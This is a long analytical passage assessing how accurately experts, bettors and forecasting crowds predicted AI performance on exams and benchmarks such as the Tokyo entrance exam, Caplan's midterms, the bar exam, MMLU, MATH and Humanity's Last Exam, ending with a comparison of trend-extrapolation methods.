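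Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and found that they gave even odds of HLMI by around 2040 to 2050. The survey defined HLMI as a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The AI Impacts definition is stricter and should give later dates, so the 2016 figure of 2061 doesn't show that experts had become more pessimistic.

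None of the 50% years can be checked yet. The only date in the table that has passed is 2025, the year by which respondents to the 2016 survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI. HLMI did not arrive, which was the more likely outcome whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 30%.

The revisions show that researchers changed their minds, but not whether the new dates are more accurate. Repeated revisions in one direction may indicate a problem, because forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. But a single large shift after ChatGPT accounts for most of the movement since 2016, and the 2019 survey found a shift in the opposite direction. If HLMI arrives in 2060, the 2022 respondents will have been right and respondents to the later surveys will have overreacted.

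## Public predictions and bets on passing a named exam

Individuals have also made public predictions in their own names about when AI would pass particular exams, and some have bet money on them. These predictions usually come with reasons, which the medians from contests and surveys mostly lack, so readers can check whether a wrong prediction resulted from faulty reasoning or bad luck.

### The University of Tokyo entrance exam

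In 2011, Japan's National Institute of Informatics started the Todai Robot Project to write a program that could get into the University of Tokyo (Todai). NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013) gives two targets. The program was to get a high score on the National Center Test, a multiple-choice exam for university applicants, by 2016, and to pass the University of Tokyo's own exam, which requires written answers, in 2021.

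Yusuke Miyao, who helped lead the project, thought the exam was a reasonable next step. Computers could already beat professionals at shogi (Japanese chess), and IBM's Watson system had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. An entrance exam has less clearly defined rules than either game, but he argued that it needs less common sense than a primary-school exam. His example of a hard question was how many days a factory that builds 3 cars a day would take to build 12. A computer could easily do the division, but in 2013 it was difficult to get one to work out from the words that it should divide.

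The researchers designed different methods for different subjects. In mathematics, the program would translate a question into a formula and pass it to a solver. In physics, it would simulate the situation, such as a weight on a spring, and pick the answer closest to the simulation. Takuya Matsuzaki, who worked on mathematics, said the design could in principle handle about half of the Center Test questions. He expected to reach the pass mark by starting with the questions that were easy for computers and gradually adding others. This assumed that more of the same work would solve the remaining half.

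In February 2016, a magazine published by the Government of Japan (2016) still gave 2021 as the target. Nine months later, the team gave up. *AI project shifting focus after robot flunks university exam again* (2016) reported that the program's standard score in its latest mock test was 57.1, no better than the year before. On the Japanese scale, the average is 50 and ten points are one standard deviation, so the program was ahead of about three-quarters of candidates if the scores followed a bell curve, but that was not enough for the University of Tokyo. The project's director, Noriko Arai, told The Japan Times (2016) that AI was bad at questions that require it "to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum".

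The team had hoped to succeed by March 2022, the end of Japan's 2021 financial year. Systems built elsewhere would probably have failed by then too, since the MMLU record that month was 67.5% and the published record on MATH was still 6.9%. The project was therefore too optimistic about the whole field as well as its own methods, whereas the Hypermind crowd was too pessimistic.

The weakness that Arai described didn't last much longer. In March 2023, a year after the abandoned deadline, researchers reported that GPT-4 had passed the essay part of the American bar exam, which requires candidates to understand long and deliberately confusing descriptions of a situation. The result doesn't show that GPT-4 could have got into the University of Tokyo, because that entrance exam is different and in another language.

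A research target is also not quite a forecast. The institute hoped the project would reunite a field that had been divided since the 1980s, and an ambitious date can help with that even if the researchers expect to miss it.

### Caplan's economics midterms

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT his latest labour economics midterm in January 2023. It scored 31 out of 100, a D. His colleague Alex Tabarrok had told him that AI could already beat most of their students. Caplan took the result as evidence that enthusiasts pick out only the best answers.

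Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, drew the opposite conclusion. In Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he points out that ten years earlier a program usually couldn't give even a coherent answer to an economics question. By that standard, a D was remarkable progress. He challenged Caplan to a bet, and Caplan's *AI Bet!* sets out the terms:

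- By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI system that Barnett chooses. The system gets one attempt at each.
- Caplan will mark the answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins $500 if the system gets an A or A− on at least five of the six, and otherwise Caplan wins $500.
- Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, or another economist they both accept, who may replace an unfair exam with an earlier one. If the judge throws out more than four exams, the bet is off.
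- Barnett paid his $500 in advance, and the terms include an adjustment for expected inflation.

Caplan argued mainly from a base rate. He thought at least 95% of new technologies "grossly" overpromise and underdeliver, and saw no strong reason to treat AI as an exception. One of his readers objected that anyone who follows this rule will be right 95% of the time and miss every technology that changes the world. The base rate is also weak evidence about whether an AI would get an A, because a technology can disappoint its investors and still pass economics exams.

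GPT-4 came out two months later. Caplan and Barnett each marked its answers to the same midterm, and Caplan then tried it on an exam for a new course, in case the midterm had leaked into its training data.

| System | Exam | Marked by | Score | Needed for an A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labour economics, 2022 | Caplan | 31 out of 100 | 60 |
| GPT-4 | Labour economics, 2022 | Caplan | 73 out of 100 | 60 |
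| GPT-4 | Labour economics, 2022 | Barnett | 66 out of 100 | 60 |
| GPT-4 | Economic problems and public policies, 2023 | Caplan | 74 out of 90 | 50 |

The last score was the highest in the class, as Caplan reported in April in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

In Caplan's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he wrote that he wouldn't have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B three years later and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He said this after seeing the result, but it fits his decision to bet in January. If a system has a probability *p* of getting an A on each exam, and the exams are independent, Barnett's chance of winning is

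$$p^6 + 6p^5(1-p).$$

An even mix of As and Bs means *p* = 50%, which gives Barnett an 11% chance. After GPT-4's first A, Caplan put his own chance of winning at 10% to 15%, which implies a *p* of about 90%. The two men's odds had almost exactly reversed in three months. Caplan conceded that base rates had "clearly failed" him.

However, he didn't concede the bet, which runs until 2029. Bettors in a later market on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, gave him a 7% chance of winning, according to the list of related questions under *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

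The scores depended partly on luck. Caplan gave GPT-4 73 points and Barnett gave it 66, but the points were split differently. Caplan gave 41 of the 60 points for the true-or-false questions and 32 of the 40 for the short answers, while Barnett gave 49 and 17. This was partly because GPT-4 took the exam separately for each of them. When asked whether severe credit market imperfections would make a selfish person keener to stay in education, it said no in Caplan's run and yes, the right answer, in Barnett's. On a question about inflation and the minimum wage, its two answers were similar, but Caplan gave 17 points out of 20 and Barnett gave 8.

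Caplan has a conflict of interest, since he writes the exams, marks them and loses $500 if the marks are high. But he gave GPT-4 a higher score than Barnett did, even though Barnett wanted it to do well and was trying to copy Caplan's strict marking. Some questions also reward knowing what Caplan thinks. GPT-4 lost 5 points out of 15 on whether effective altruists should fund a universal basic income, partly for writing that it might be less effective than other causes, when Caplan considers it clearly worse. One reader complained that he was marking down a political disagreement. Whether a system wins the bet could therefore depend more on how much Caplan it has read than on how good it is at economics.

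### The American bar exam

A few weeks before Caplan's first test, the legal scholars Bommarito and Katz (2022) tested an OpenAI model closely related to ChatGPT on the bar exam, which most American states require lawyers to pass. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* covers only the multiple-choice part, which has about 200 questions and usually counts for half of the total score. The model got 50.3% right, compared with an average of 68% for students.

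This part has no pass mark of its own. Bommarito and Katz estimated that a score of 58% to 62% is enough in many states if the candidate does adequately on the rest of the exam. They found the right answer among the model's top two choices 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that often ranks the right answer in its top two may need only a modest improvement to pass. They wrote that it was "quite possible" that a model would pass this part within "0-18 months".

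It took less than three months. On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI launched GPT-4, the two scholars and their co-authors reported that it had scored 75.7%, a result later published in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024). In Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Just the Beginning*, Katz recalled that after the first paper, people had told him AI would eventually manage the multiple-choice questions but never the essays. The new paper reported that GPT-4 had passed the essays too.

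This is the most accurate of the four predictions, but it is hard to score because "quite possible" could mean 40% or 90%. On a yes-or-no question about the 18-month deadline, the Brier penalty would be 0.36 at 40% and 0.01 at 90%. Even a forecaster who privately expected a pass to take a year could have written the same sentence.

The reasons Bommarito and Katz gave for the 18-month prediction also changed. In 2022, they cited the history of similar problems and "anecdotal evidence" about the then-unreleased GPT-4 and Bloom, a family of open models. In the 2024 paper, they attributed the prediction to the rate of improvement between two earlier OpenAI models. Those models scored 34.2% and 45.1% in the new tests, so the trend does support optimism.

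It matters to anyone copying Bommarito and Katz's method whether they extrapolated from older models or had heard about GPT-4. Anyone with access to the older models could have extrapolated, but few people had heard anything reliable about GPT-4. A participant in the 2022 Hypermind contest knew GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the model's release, so a model that could pass the bar exam probably existed when Bommarito and Katz made their prediction. The main uncertainty was when OpenAI would release it and who would test it. Katz doesn't seem to have had access by then, since he was invited to help test GPT-4 after his first paper.

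The choice of prompt could have changed the result if the scores had been closer to the pass mark, but all of them were far enough from it that the prompt made no difference. The older model's 50.3% was its result with the best prompt and settings, and it averaged 45.1% in the later tests, which used a different practice exam. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, by Eric Martínez, reports that GPT-4 scored 70.9% with a minimal prompt and 79.5% with the most helpful one.

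A bet on the whole exam would be slightly less secure, because Katz and his co-authors marked the essays themselves and didn't report using the official marking guides. Martínez thinks the essay scores may be too high. But GPT-4's total was 28 points above the 270 that most states require, so he accepts that only wildly wrong essay marks would turn the pass into a fail.

A bet on whether GPT-4 would reach the top 10% of candidates, as OpenAI claimed it had, would depend on which candidates it was compared with. Martínez estimates that the same score is near the 90th percentile of people who sat the exam in February, most of whom had failed before, but at about the 68th percentile of those who sat it in July and the 62nd of first-time candidates. The original researchers reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, but the dispute doesn't affect how the 2022 prediction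 is scored, because that prediction was only about passing.

### The 2020 question on MMLU

The question *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020) opened on Metaculus on 28 September 2020, soon after MMLU came out. Forecasters predict a date rather than a score, and the question can stay open until the end of 2040.

When 86 people had made forecasts, the crowd's median date was in the summer of 2025. It moved only slightly between updates, from 12 July to 28 July and then to 6 August. The crowd wasn't very sure, though. When the median was 28 July, it put a quarter of its probability before November 2024 and a quarter after early September 2026, including about 1% after 2039.

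The title doesn't define "competency", and the definition matters a lot. In March 2025, two years after GPT-4 averaged 86.4%, the Metaculus median was still 6 August 2025. An average at that level was evidently not enough, so the question must require either a higher average or a minimum score in each subject.

A minimum score in each subject can be much harder to reach than it sounds. Gema and colleagues rechecked 100 virology questions and found that the answer key was wrong on 33 of them, so a system that made no mistakes would score at most 67%. If the rule required 80% in every subject, better models might never satisfy it unless they had memorised the wrong answers, and a forecaster who was right about AI progress could be wrong about the pass date by many years.

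Barnett made a bet with this kind of condition. Before GPT-4 made him confident about Caplan's midterms, he and Tamay Besiroglu, another AI researcher, offered to bet at even odds that AI progress would be slow. Under the terms quoted on Manifold, they would win if no more than one of a list of milestones happened by the start of 2026. The milestones included scoring above 80% on all the MMLU subjects and scoring above 90% on MATH without a calculator. The MATH record reached 94.8% by the start of 2025. The errors in the virology questions could therefore have helped Barnett and Besiroglu by keeping scores on that subject below 80%, although the errors have nothing to do with how fast AI was improving.

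### Who makes public bets

A bet needs two people who disagree. Someone who thought in January 2023 that Barnett had a 50% chance of winning had no reason to take either side at even odds, so we can't infer from the bet how many people held that view. AI Impacts invites researchers to its surveys without knowing what they think, so its surveys may include some with moderate views.

Well-known bets are also not typical of bets in general. Caplan's became well known partly because GPT-4 exceeded his expectations so quickly. If AI had improved from a D to a C in 2023, as he expected, far fewer people would have written about the bet.

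The reversal was more striking because Caplan had, according to Barnett, won 24 public bets in a row. After the 21st win, Caplan asked on Econlib what could confirm his "superior sagacity" if such a streak didn't. But a bettor who accepts only bets he is 97% likely to win has about a 48% chance of winning 24 in a row. In the 21st bet, Caplan staked $100 against a friend's $50 that Elizabeth Warren would not be elected president, a bet worth taking if he thought his chance of winning was above 67%. Winning it doesn't show whether he thought the chance was 70% or 99%, or which figure was right.

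Finding opponents who will accept such terms takes a different skill from predicting AI. One reader, commenting on Econlib (2017), thought that 14 wins on a single subject would be much more impressive than one win on each of 14 subjects, since Caplan might know little about some of those subjects. His opponents are also not a random sample. When he won an earlier bet, readers on Econlib (2016) asked why the loser had accepted worse odds than a prediction market offered. One suggested that betting publicly against Caplan must have had some value beyond the money.

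One of the slow-progress bettors, apparently Barnett, studies AI for a living but later admitted on Manifold that his timelines had been too long and that he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones. Extending past trends would have shown that he and Besiroglu would probably lose unless progress slowed a lot.

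## Forecasts for Humanity's Last Exam and other harder tests

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that the best models scored above 90% on MMLU by 2025, which left little room for error in forecasting further gains. Researchers wrote harder tests, and many who forecast scores on them had already seen Minerva and GPT-4 exceed expectations. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best known of these tests, some crowds expected more progress than the official scores showed, whereas the 2021 crowd had expected too little.

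### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions on more than 100 academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, collected them from nearly 1,000 specialists, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees. About 14% of the questions include an image. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the exam, and the rest need a short, exact answer, which a separate AI model checks against the answer key.

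Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, but they could only enter questions that several leading models got wrong or, for multiple-choice questions, answered no better than chance. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that of more than 70,000 submissions, 13,000 passed this filter and went to human reviewers. Roughly four out of five were therefore too easy for the models of the time.

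The first scores are hard to interpret because the organisers had already removed the questions that models could answer. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.8% in early 2025, and no other model did much better. A new model with different weaknesses could gain several points without being much better overall, so forecasters had a good reason to expect a quick rise. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, called it "plausible" that models would exceed 50% by the end of the year. Like "quite possible" in the bar exam prediction, this is too vague to score.

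### What the crowds expected

Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) opened on 18 March and asked for the best score on the full exam before 2026. The median forecast fell from 64.6% with 14 forecasters to 55.4% with 24, and to 50.1% with 60 by early November. At that point, a quarter of the probability was below 38.6% and a quarter was above 61.6%.

In May 2025, two markets on Manifold, a play-money site, gave different odds for the same outcome. Traders in *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025* gave a 55% chance of a score above 50%. *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* split the scale into ten brackets, and those above 50% added up to 37%. The markets had very similar rules, so a trader could have made an almost certain profit by betting against a score above 50% in the first and for it in the second. The size of the gap suggests that few people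 were comparing the two markets.

The bracketed market's forecast later rose. One trader, who thought the gains from building larger models were running out, complained that its average of 53.6% was "quite high". Another had written that "anything 30+ is honestly scary territory".

### The score with and without tools

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 38.3% on the Center for AI Safety's list. That was still the highest score there on 2 February 2026, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), so it was almost certainly the official record at the end of 2025. GPT-5 had 25.3% and xAI's Grok 4 had 24.5% in the January list given by the University of Sydney (2026). As with GPT-4 and MMLU in 2023, one release accounted for much of the year's result.

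Systems that can search the web or run programs did better. The video-call company Zoom collects developer-reported scores for these systems in its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web before answering, scored 26.6% on 2 February 2025, three times o1's score. Grok 4 Heavy reached 44.4% in July, GPT-5.2 Pro 50.0% on 11 December, and Zoom's own system 53.0% on 29 December.

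Whether the crowds' forecasts were too high depends on which score they are judged against, 38.3% or 53.0%. The table gives the approximate percentile where each score fell in each forecast. The Manifold figures assume that traders spread their probability evenly within each bracket, and the 10th percentile for Metaculus assumes a bell curve below the median.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median | Percentile of 38.3% (no tools) | Percentile of 53.0% (tools) |
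|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, first 14 forecasters | 64.6% | 10 | 29 |
| Metaculus, early November | 50.1% | 25 | 56 |
| Manifold's bracketed market, May | 44% | 39 | 67 |
| Manifold's bracketed market, later | 53% | 19 | 49 |

Compared with scores achieved without tools, these forecasts were all 6 to 26 points too high. Compared with scores achieved with tools, the later forecasts from both sites were within 3 points, and only the first Metaculus forecast was clearly too high. The crowds were much less overconfident than Hypermind's had been. Even in the worst case in the table, the result fell at the 10th percentile of the forecast, which is inside a 90% interval.

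Manifold's bracketed market uses Scale AI's leaderboard, as long as it is up to date. That leaderboard mostly tests models without tools, so the rule favours the lower score and the answer is the 30–40% bracket. Traders gave that bracket a 13% chance in the later forecast. The Metaculus question's title specifies the full exam but doesn't mention tools, so some forecasters may have been predicting the higher score with tools.

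Traders asked whether tools counted. One answered that "no matter what tools you add to AI, it still remains AI", and another asked whether that included a live chat with human experts. The market's creator, who had built up a large position, rewrote the rules so that a doubtful case would depend on a consensus of reliable sources or on Manifold's moderators. This removed the conflict of interest that Steinhardt had as both forecaster and judge, but it didn't settle the question about tools.

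Extrapolating past trends also produced different forecasts for systems with and without tools. Official scores without tools rose from about 9% in February 2025 to 25.3% in early August, and a straight line through those points reaches 38% to 40% at the end of the year, which would have been an excellent forecast. A line through the February and July scores with tools reaches 64%, which is 11 points too high. A forecaster who entered 50% was therefore expecting progress to slow down if they thought tools counted, and to speed up if they thought tools didn't.

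Scores on the text-only part of the exam could also mislead. Zoom lists 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy on the 2,158 questions without images, against 44.4% on the full set. If both runs used the same settings, the system correctly answered only about 16 of the 342 image questions. Someone who read in July that Grok had passed 50% might have thought the forecast for December had already come true.

Scores with tools may also be too high. Copies of the questions and articles discussing them are on the web, so a system that searches may find the answer instead of working it out. Some developers block known copies, but this doesn't catch everything. The organisers removed many easily searched questions in April 2025, after the Metaculus question had opened, though Scale AI reports that models' scores stayed about the same.

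By 6 December, traders in Manifold's *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025* gave an 11% chance of a score above 50%. Five days later, OpenAI reported exactly 50.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro, which is not above 50% but would have fallen in the bracketed market's 50–60% range. Zoom then reported its 53.0% with two days left. The rules accept Scale AI's leaderboard "or other credible sources", so the traders' doubts were justified unless Zoom's claim about its own product counts as credible.

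The forecasts look better when their errors are measured in time. By late November 2026, the top score on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard was 54.8%, so models without tools passed the November 2025 median of 50.1% less than eleven months late. With tools, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 64.7% in April 2026, almost exactly what the first 14 Metaculus forecasters had expected about three months earlier.

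### Five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey that covers more kinds of test. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked for the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of 2025, and 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results:

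| Benchmark | Best score given at first | Median forecast | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |

FrontierMath is the only one that closely resembles an exam. It consists of hundreds of original mathematics problems, each with an answer that a program can check and that is almost impossible to guess. The problems typically take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. Cybench is partly exam-like. Its 40 tasks come from hacking competitions. Each has a definite solution, but a system has to find it by probing software.

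The other three are closer to samples of work. On SWE-bench Verified, a system fixes 500 bugs that users reported in real software. OSWorld tests ordinary computer tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts. On RE-Bench, a system tries to improve machine-learning code, and a score of 1 means it matched an expert's reference solution. The maximum is well above 1, so systems could still improve on the result of 1.13.

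Respondents' forecasts were very close for both the mathematics exam and the machine-learning tasks, and their largest error was on Cybench. They were not consistently more accurate for one kind of test. All five forecasts were far more accurate than the 2021 crowd's one-year forecast for MATH.

Some of the results are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI notes that newer, untested models might have scored higher. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error. The corrected figure is almost the same as the 72.4% that computer science students scored.

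### How one announcement changed the forecasts

About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2%. (The organisers treated the 24% as a best guess, because they weren't sure the result met their limit on cost.)

People who answered before OpenAI's announcement had a median FrontierMath forecast below 24% for the end of 2025. The record score passed that one-year forecast within weeks. If AI Digest had closed the survey the day before the announcement, its forecast would have been at least 16 points too low, and it would have looked like another case of a crowd underestimating AI progress in mathematics.

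If the published median of 40% covers everyone, and more than half of the early group answered below 24%, then the median among people who answered after the announcement was at least 40%. The near-perfect forecast therefore combines answers from one group that were far too low with answers from people who had just seen the record rise twelvefold. The second group still had to judge how much further scores would rise in a year, and Steinhardt faced a similar problem after Minerva came out in 2022.

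The same announcement may have made the SWE-bench Verified forecast worse. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, and some respondents used about 72% as their starting point. But Binksmith and colleagues didn't count that score, because they understood it to be the best of five attempts at each problem, and the rules allowed one. The eligible record was 62% in December and had reached only 70% by the following May. The median forecast of 88% was 16 points above 72%. Adding 16 points to the eligible 62% would have given 78%, which is closer to the result.

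Respondents also gave reasons for expecting a high score. Companies compete on this benchmark and often put it first in their announcements, and scores on many tests rise quickly once they reach the middle of the scale. Epoch AI found these arguments broadly right and was puzzled that the record stopped near 81%. In its own tests, models had together solved 87% of the problems, so for the median forecast to come true, a single system had to do slightly better than all of those models combined.

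The Cybench forecasts started from a baseline that was too low. The organisers at AI Digest told respondents that the record was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45% for o1. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

A few dozen people explained their Cybench forecasts. Many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because this could bring unwelcome scrutiny. Others said the tasks were very hard but didn't consider how fast scores had been rising. The concern about publication was sensible, but companies were less reluctant to publish than these forecasters expected.

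The survey also asked whether OpenAI would rate a new model as more dangerous than o1-preview, its model from September 2024. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, which gives an average Brier penalty of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the weapons question unscored because OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025. Without that question, the average penalty is 0.14, considerably better than guessing.

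### Who the respondents were

AI Digest found most of its respondents through posts on X and its own newsletter. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys did. Three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

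The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) recruited people for their forecasting skill or expert knowledge, but AI Digest let anyone take its survey and made every question optional. Some respondents had strong credentials, including Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI timelines and came third, and Peter Wildeford, a leading forecaster who came 14th. But the survey mostly reached people who already expected fast progress, so it can't show whether the superforecasters who underestimated MATH had since adjusted their expectations.

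The results give only limited support to the idea that the forecasts were accurate because enthusiasts always predict high scores and scores in 2025 happened to be high. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did tend to give higher benchmark forecasts, but they were slightly less accurate than those with later dates, by a margin that could easily be chance. Both groups had chosen to answer a survey about AI progress, though, so even the more cautious group may have followed the field more closely than a typical Metaculus or Hypermind forecaster.

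### Whether the errors changed direction

At least one older forecast was too high. In February 2022, Eli Lifland (elifland, 2022) posted a Metaculus question about how well AI would answer questions on long texts by 2025. The crowd forecast 80.6, and the result was 69.7. The best recorded score on a test can stay low if few laboratories use it, which wasn't a problem for MATH and MMLU because they appeared in almost every major announcement.

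If results with tools don't count, the Metaculus crowd's July 2022 median for MATH in 2025 was too low, and its 2025 median for HLE was too high. But only 60 people had answered the HLE question by November, and they weren't necessarily the same people who had forecast MATH, so this doesn't show that individual forecasters had corrected themselves. Four of the five results in AI Digest's survey were still above the respondents' medians, though two were only barely above.

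Experts may still be underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, now surveys LEAP, a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel's median expert forecast a 2026 score of 14% on the hard level of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems whose contest format makes it closer to an exam than to everyday programming. A system has already scored 33% on one set of those problems, more than twice the forecast, though this isn't a final result because sets can differ in difficulty.

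AI Digest has also run a survey for 2026, which nobody can score in full until the year ends. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, is asking what the best HLE score will be on 18 December 2026. Its question names the exact column of the Center for AI Safety's dashboard that will decide the answer, which avoids much of the earlier confusion.

The exam now has several versions. The Center for AI Safety maintains HLE-Rolling, which it updates with corrections from outside experts and other users. The latest release, in September 2026, replaced some easy questions with harder ones. Scale Labs describes it as a replacement for the original once the best models reach the highest score that the original's errors allow. Another version is HLE-Diamond, on which Scale Labs reports a top score of 60.6%. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, now includes HLE-Diamond in its main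 index and lists the original among its legacy tests, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. A new forecasting question about HLE therefore has to specify the version as well as the rule on tools.

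## Why the early forecasts were too low

Most forecasts from 2021 and 2022 underestimated progress on language tests, but not all in the same way. The ranges in this table are 90% intervals, except for the AI Impacts survey, where the range is 80%.

| Forecasters and question | Time ahead | Median compared with result | Result inside stated range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind 2021, MATH | 9 months | 38 points too low | No |
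| Hypermind 2021, MMLU | 9 months | 10 points too low | No |
| Hypermind 2021, two vision tests | 9 months | 2 points too low, 4 points too high | Yes, both |
| Hypermind 2022, MMLU | 11 months | 14 points too low | No |
| Hypermind 2022, MATH | 11 months | 5.5 points too low | Yes |
| Steinhardt 2022, MMLU and MATH | 11 months | 4 points too low, 3 points too high | Yes, both |
| AI Impacts 2022, nine tasks done by 2023 | Open-ended | All too late | One of nine |
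| XPT superforecasters, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY | About 2 years | All too low | Yes, all three |
| XPT experts, same tests | About 2 years | All too low | Yes, all three |
| Metaculus 2022, questions on long texts | Up to 3 years | 11 points too high | Not known |
| AI Digest, five tests | 1 year | Four too low, one too high | Not known |
| Metaculus March 2025, Humanity's Last Exam | 9 months | 12 or 26 points too high, depending on tools | Yes |

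Nearly every group's median forecasts in 2021 and 2022 were too low, but results fell outside the stated ranges of only two groups: Hypermind's crowd, who were competing for an average of about $20 per forecast, and the AI Impacts respondents, who answered a short questionnaire. Lack of effort may help explain the narrow ranges. It explains the low medians less well, because participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) also gave low medians after weeks of argument.

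The table contains less independent evidence than its length suggests, because a few models account for many of the results. Minerva set the 2022 record on MATH, both 2023 records came from GPT-4, and ChatGPT did five of the nine survey tasks.

### Few scores, and old ones

Steinhardt's list of leading language models has nothing between UnifiedQA in May 2020 and Gopher in December 2021. The first Hypermind contest closed during that gap, when the MMLU record had hardly moved for most of a year. Forecasters couldn't tell whether progress had slowed or laboratories hadn't published their latest work.

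An old starting figure can lower a forecast even if the forecaster reasons well from it. The AI Digest survey asked respondents to forecast the combined annualised revenue (roughly, the latest month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. It showed them a figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

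Epoch AI later put revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the newer figure. The old figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, which few people expected.

### Extending the trend on MMLU

By July 2022, forecasters had enough MMLU scores to extrapolate a trend. The few-shot record had risen from GPT-3's 43.9% in July 2020 to Chinchilla's 67.5% in March 2022, or 1.18 points a month. At that pace, it would reach 85.2% in June 2023.

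A straight line will eventually pass 100%, so forecasters often use log-odds instead. The odds of a score *p* are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 50% score to 73%, but a 90% score only to 96%. When log-odds rise steadily, the score therefore follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at the bottom, quickly in the middle and slowly again at the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a score as an S-shaped function of the difference between a model's capability and the test's difficulty, and notes that scores generally follow roughly this shape over time.

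On MMLU, the log-odds rose from −0.245 to 0.731, or 0.0488 a month. Fifteen more months give

$$0.731 + 15 \times 0.0488 = 1.463,$$

which converts back to a score of 81.2%.

This version does not correct for guessing. If we apply the earlier correction for four-option questions and draw the line through the share of answers a model knows, the forecast rises to 83.8%.

| Method | Forecast for June 2023 | Error in points |
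|---|---|---|
| No change | 67.5% | −18.9 |
| Hypermind's median | 72.5% | −13.9 |
| Straight line in log-odds | 81.2% | −5.2 |
| Same, corrected for guessing | 83.8% | −2.6 |
| Straight line in points | 85.2% | −1.2 |
| Result | 86.4% | |

Any of the three lines would have been clearly more accurate than Hypermind's forecast. The straight line, the crudest of them, came closest, partly because of timing. It was at only about 82% when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but it had almost reached GPT-4's score by the deadline three months later.

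Trend extrapolation does much worse on MATH than on MMLU. A straight line in log-odds through the launch score of 6.9% and Minerva's 50.3% reaches 88% in June 2023, 18 points too high. Anyone who adopted the method after seeing it work on MMLU would have made a worse MATH forecast than Hypermind's.

S-curves fitted to far more data can also give wrong forecasts. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fits one to a model's accuracy, measured during training, on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. The curve matched the scores well up to 80,000 training steps but was about 11 points too high at 1.4 million. Forecasts can be too low if the curve levels off too early. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) fits an S-curve to MMLU scores that are all below 80% and takes 80% as the maximum, although GPT-4 had scored higher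 two years before.

In August 2021, extrapolation could tell a forecaster almost nothing about MMLU. Among the leading models, GPT-3 had the only score of the same kind, and one point has no slope. Adding UnifiedQA's 48.9% from October 2020 doesn't help much:

- The record rose 5 points between July and October 2020. At that pace it would have reached about 90% by June 2022.
- Counting the months without a new record up to August 2021 lowers the pace to 0.4 points a month, which gives 53%.
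- Assuming that nothing would change gives 49%.

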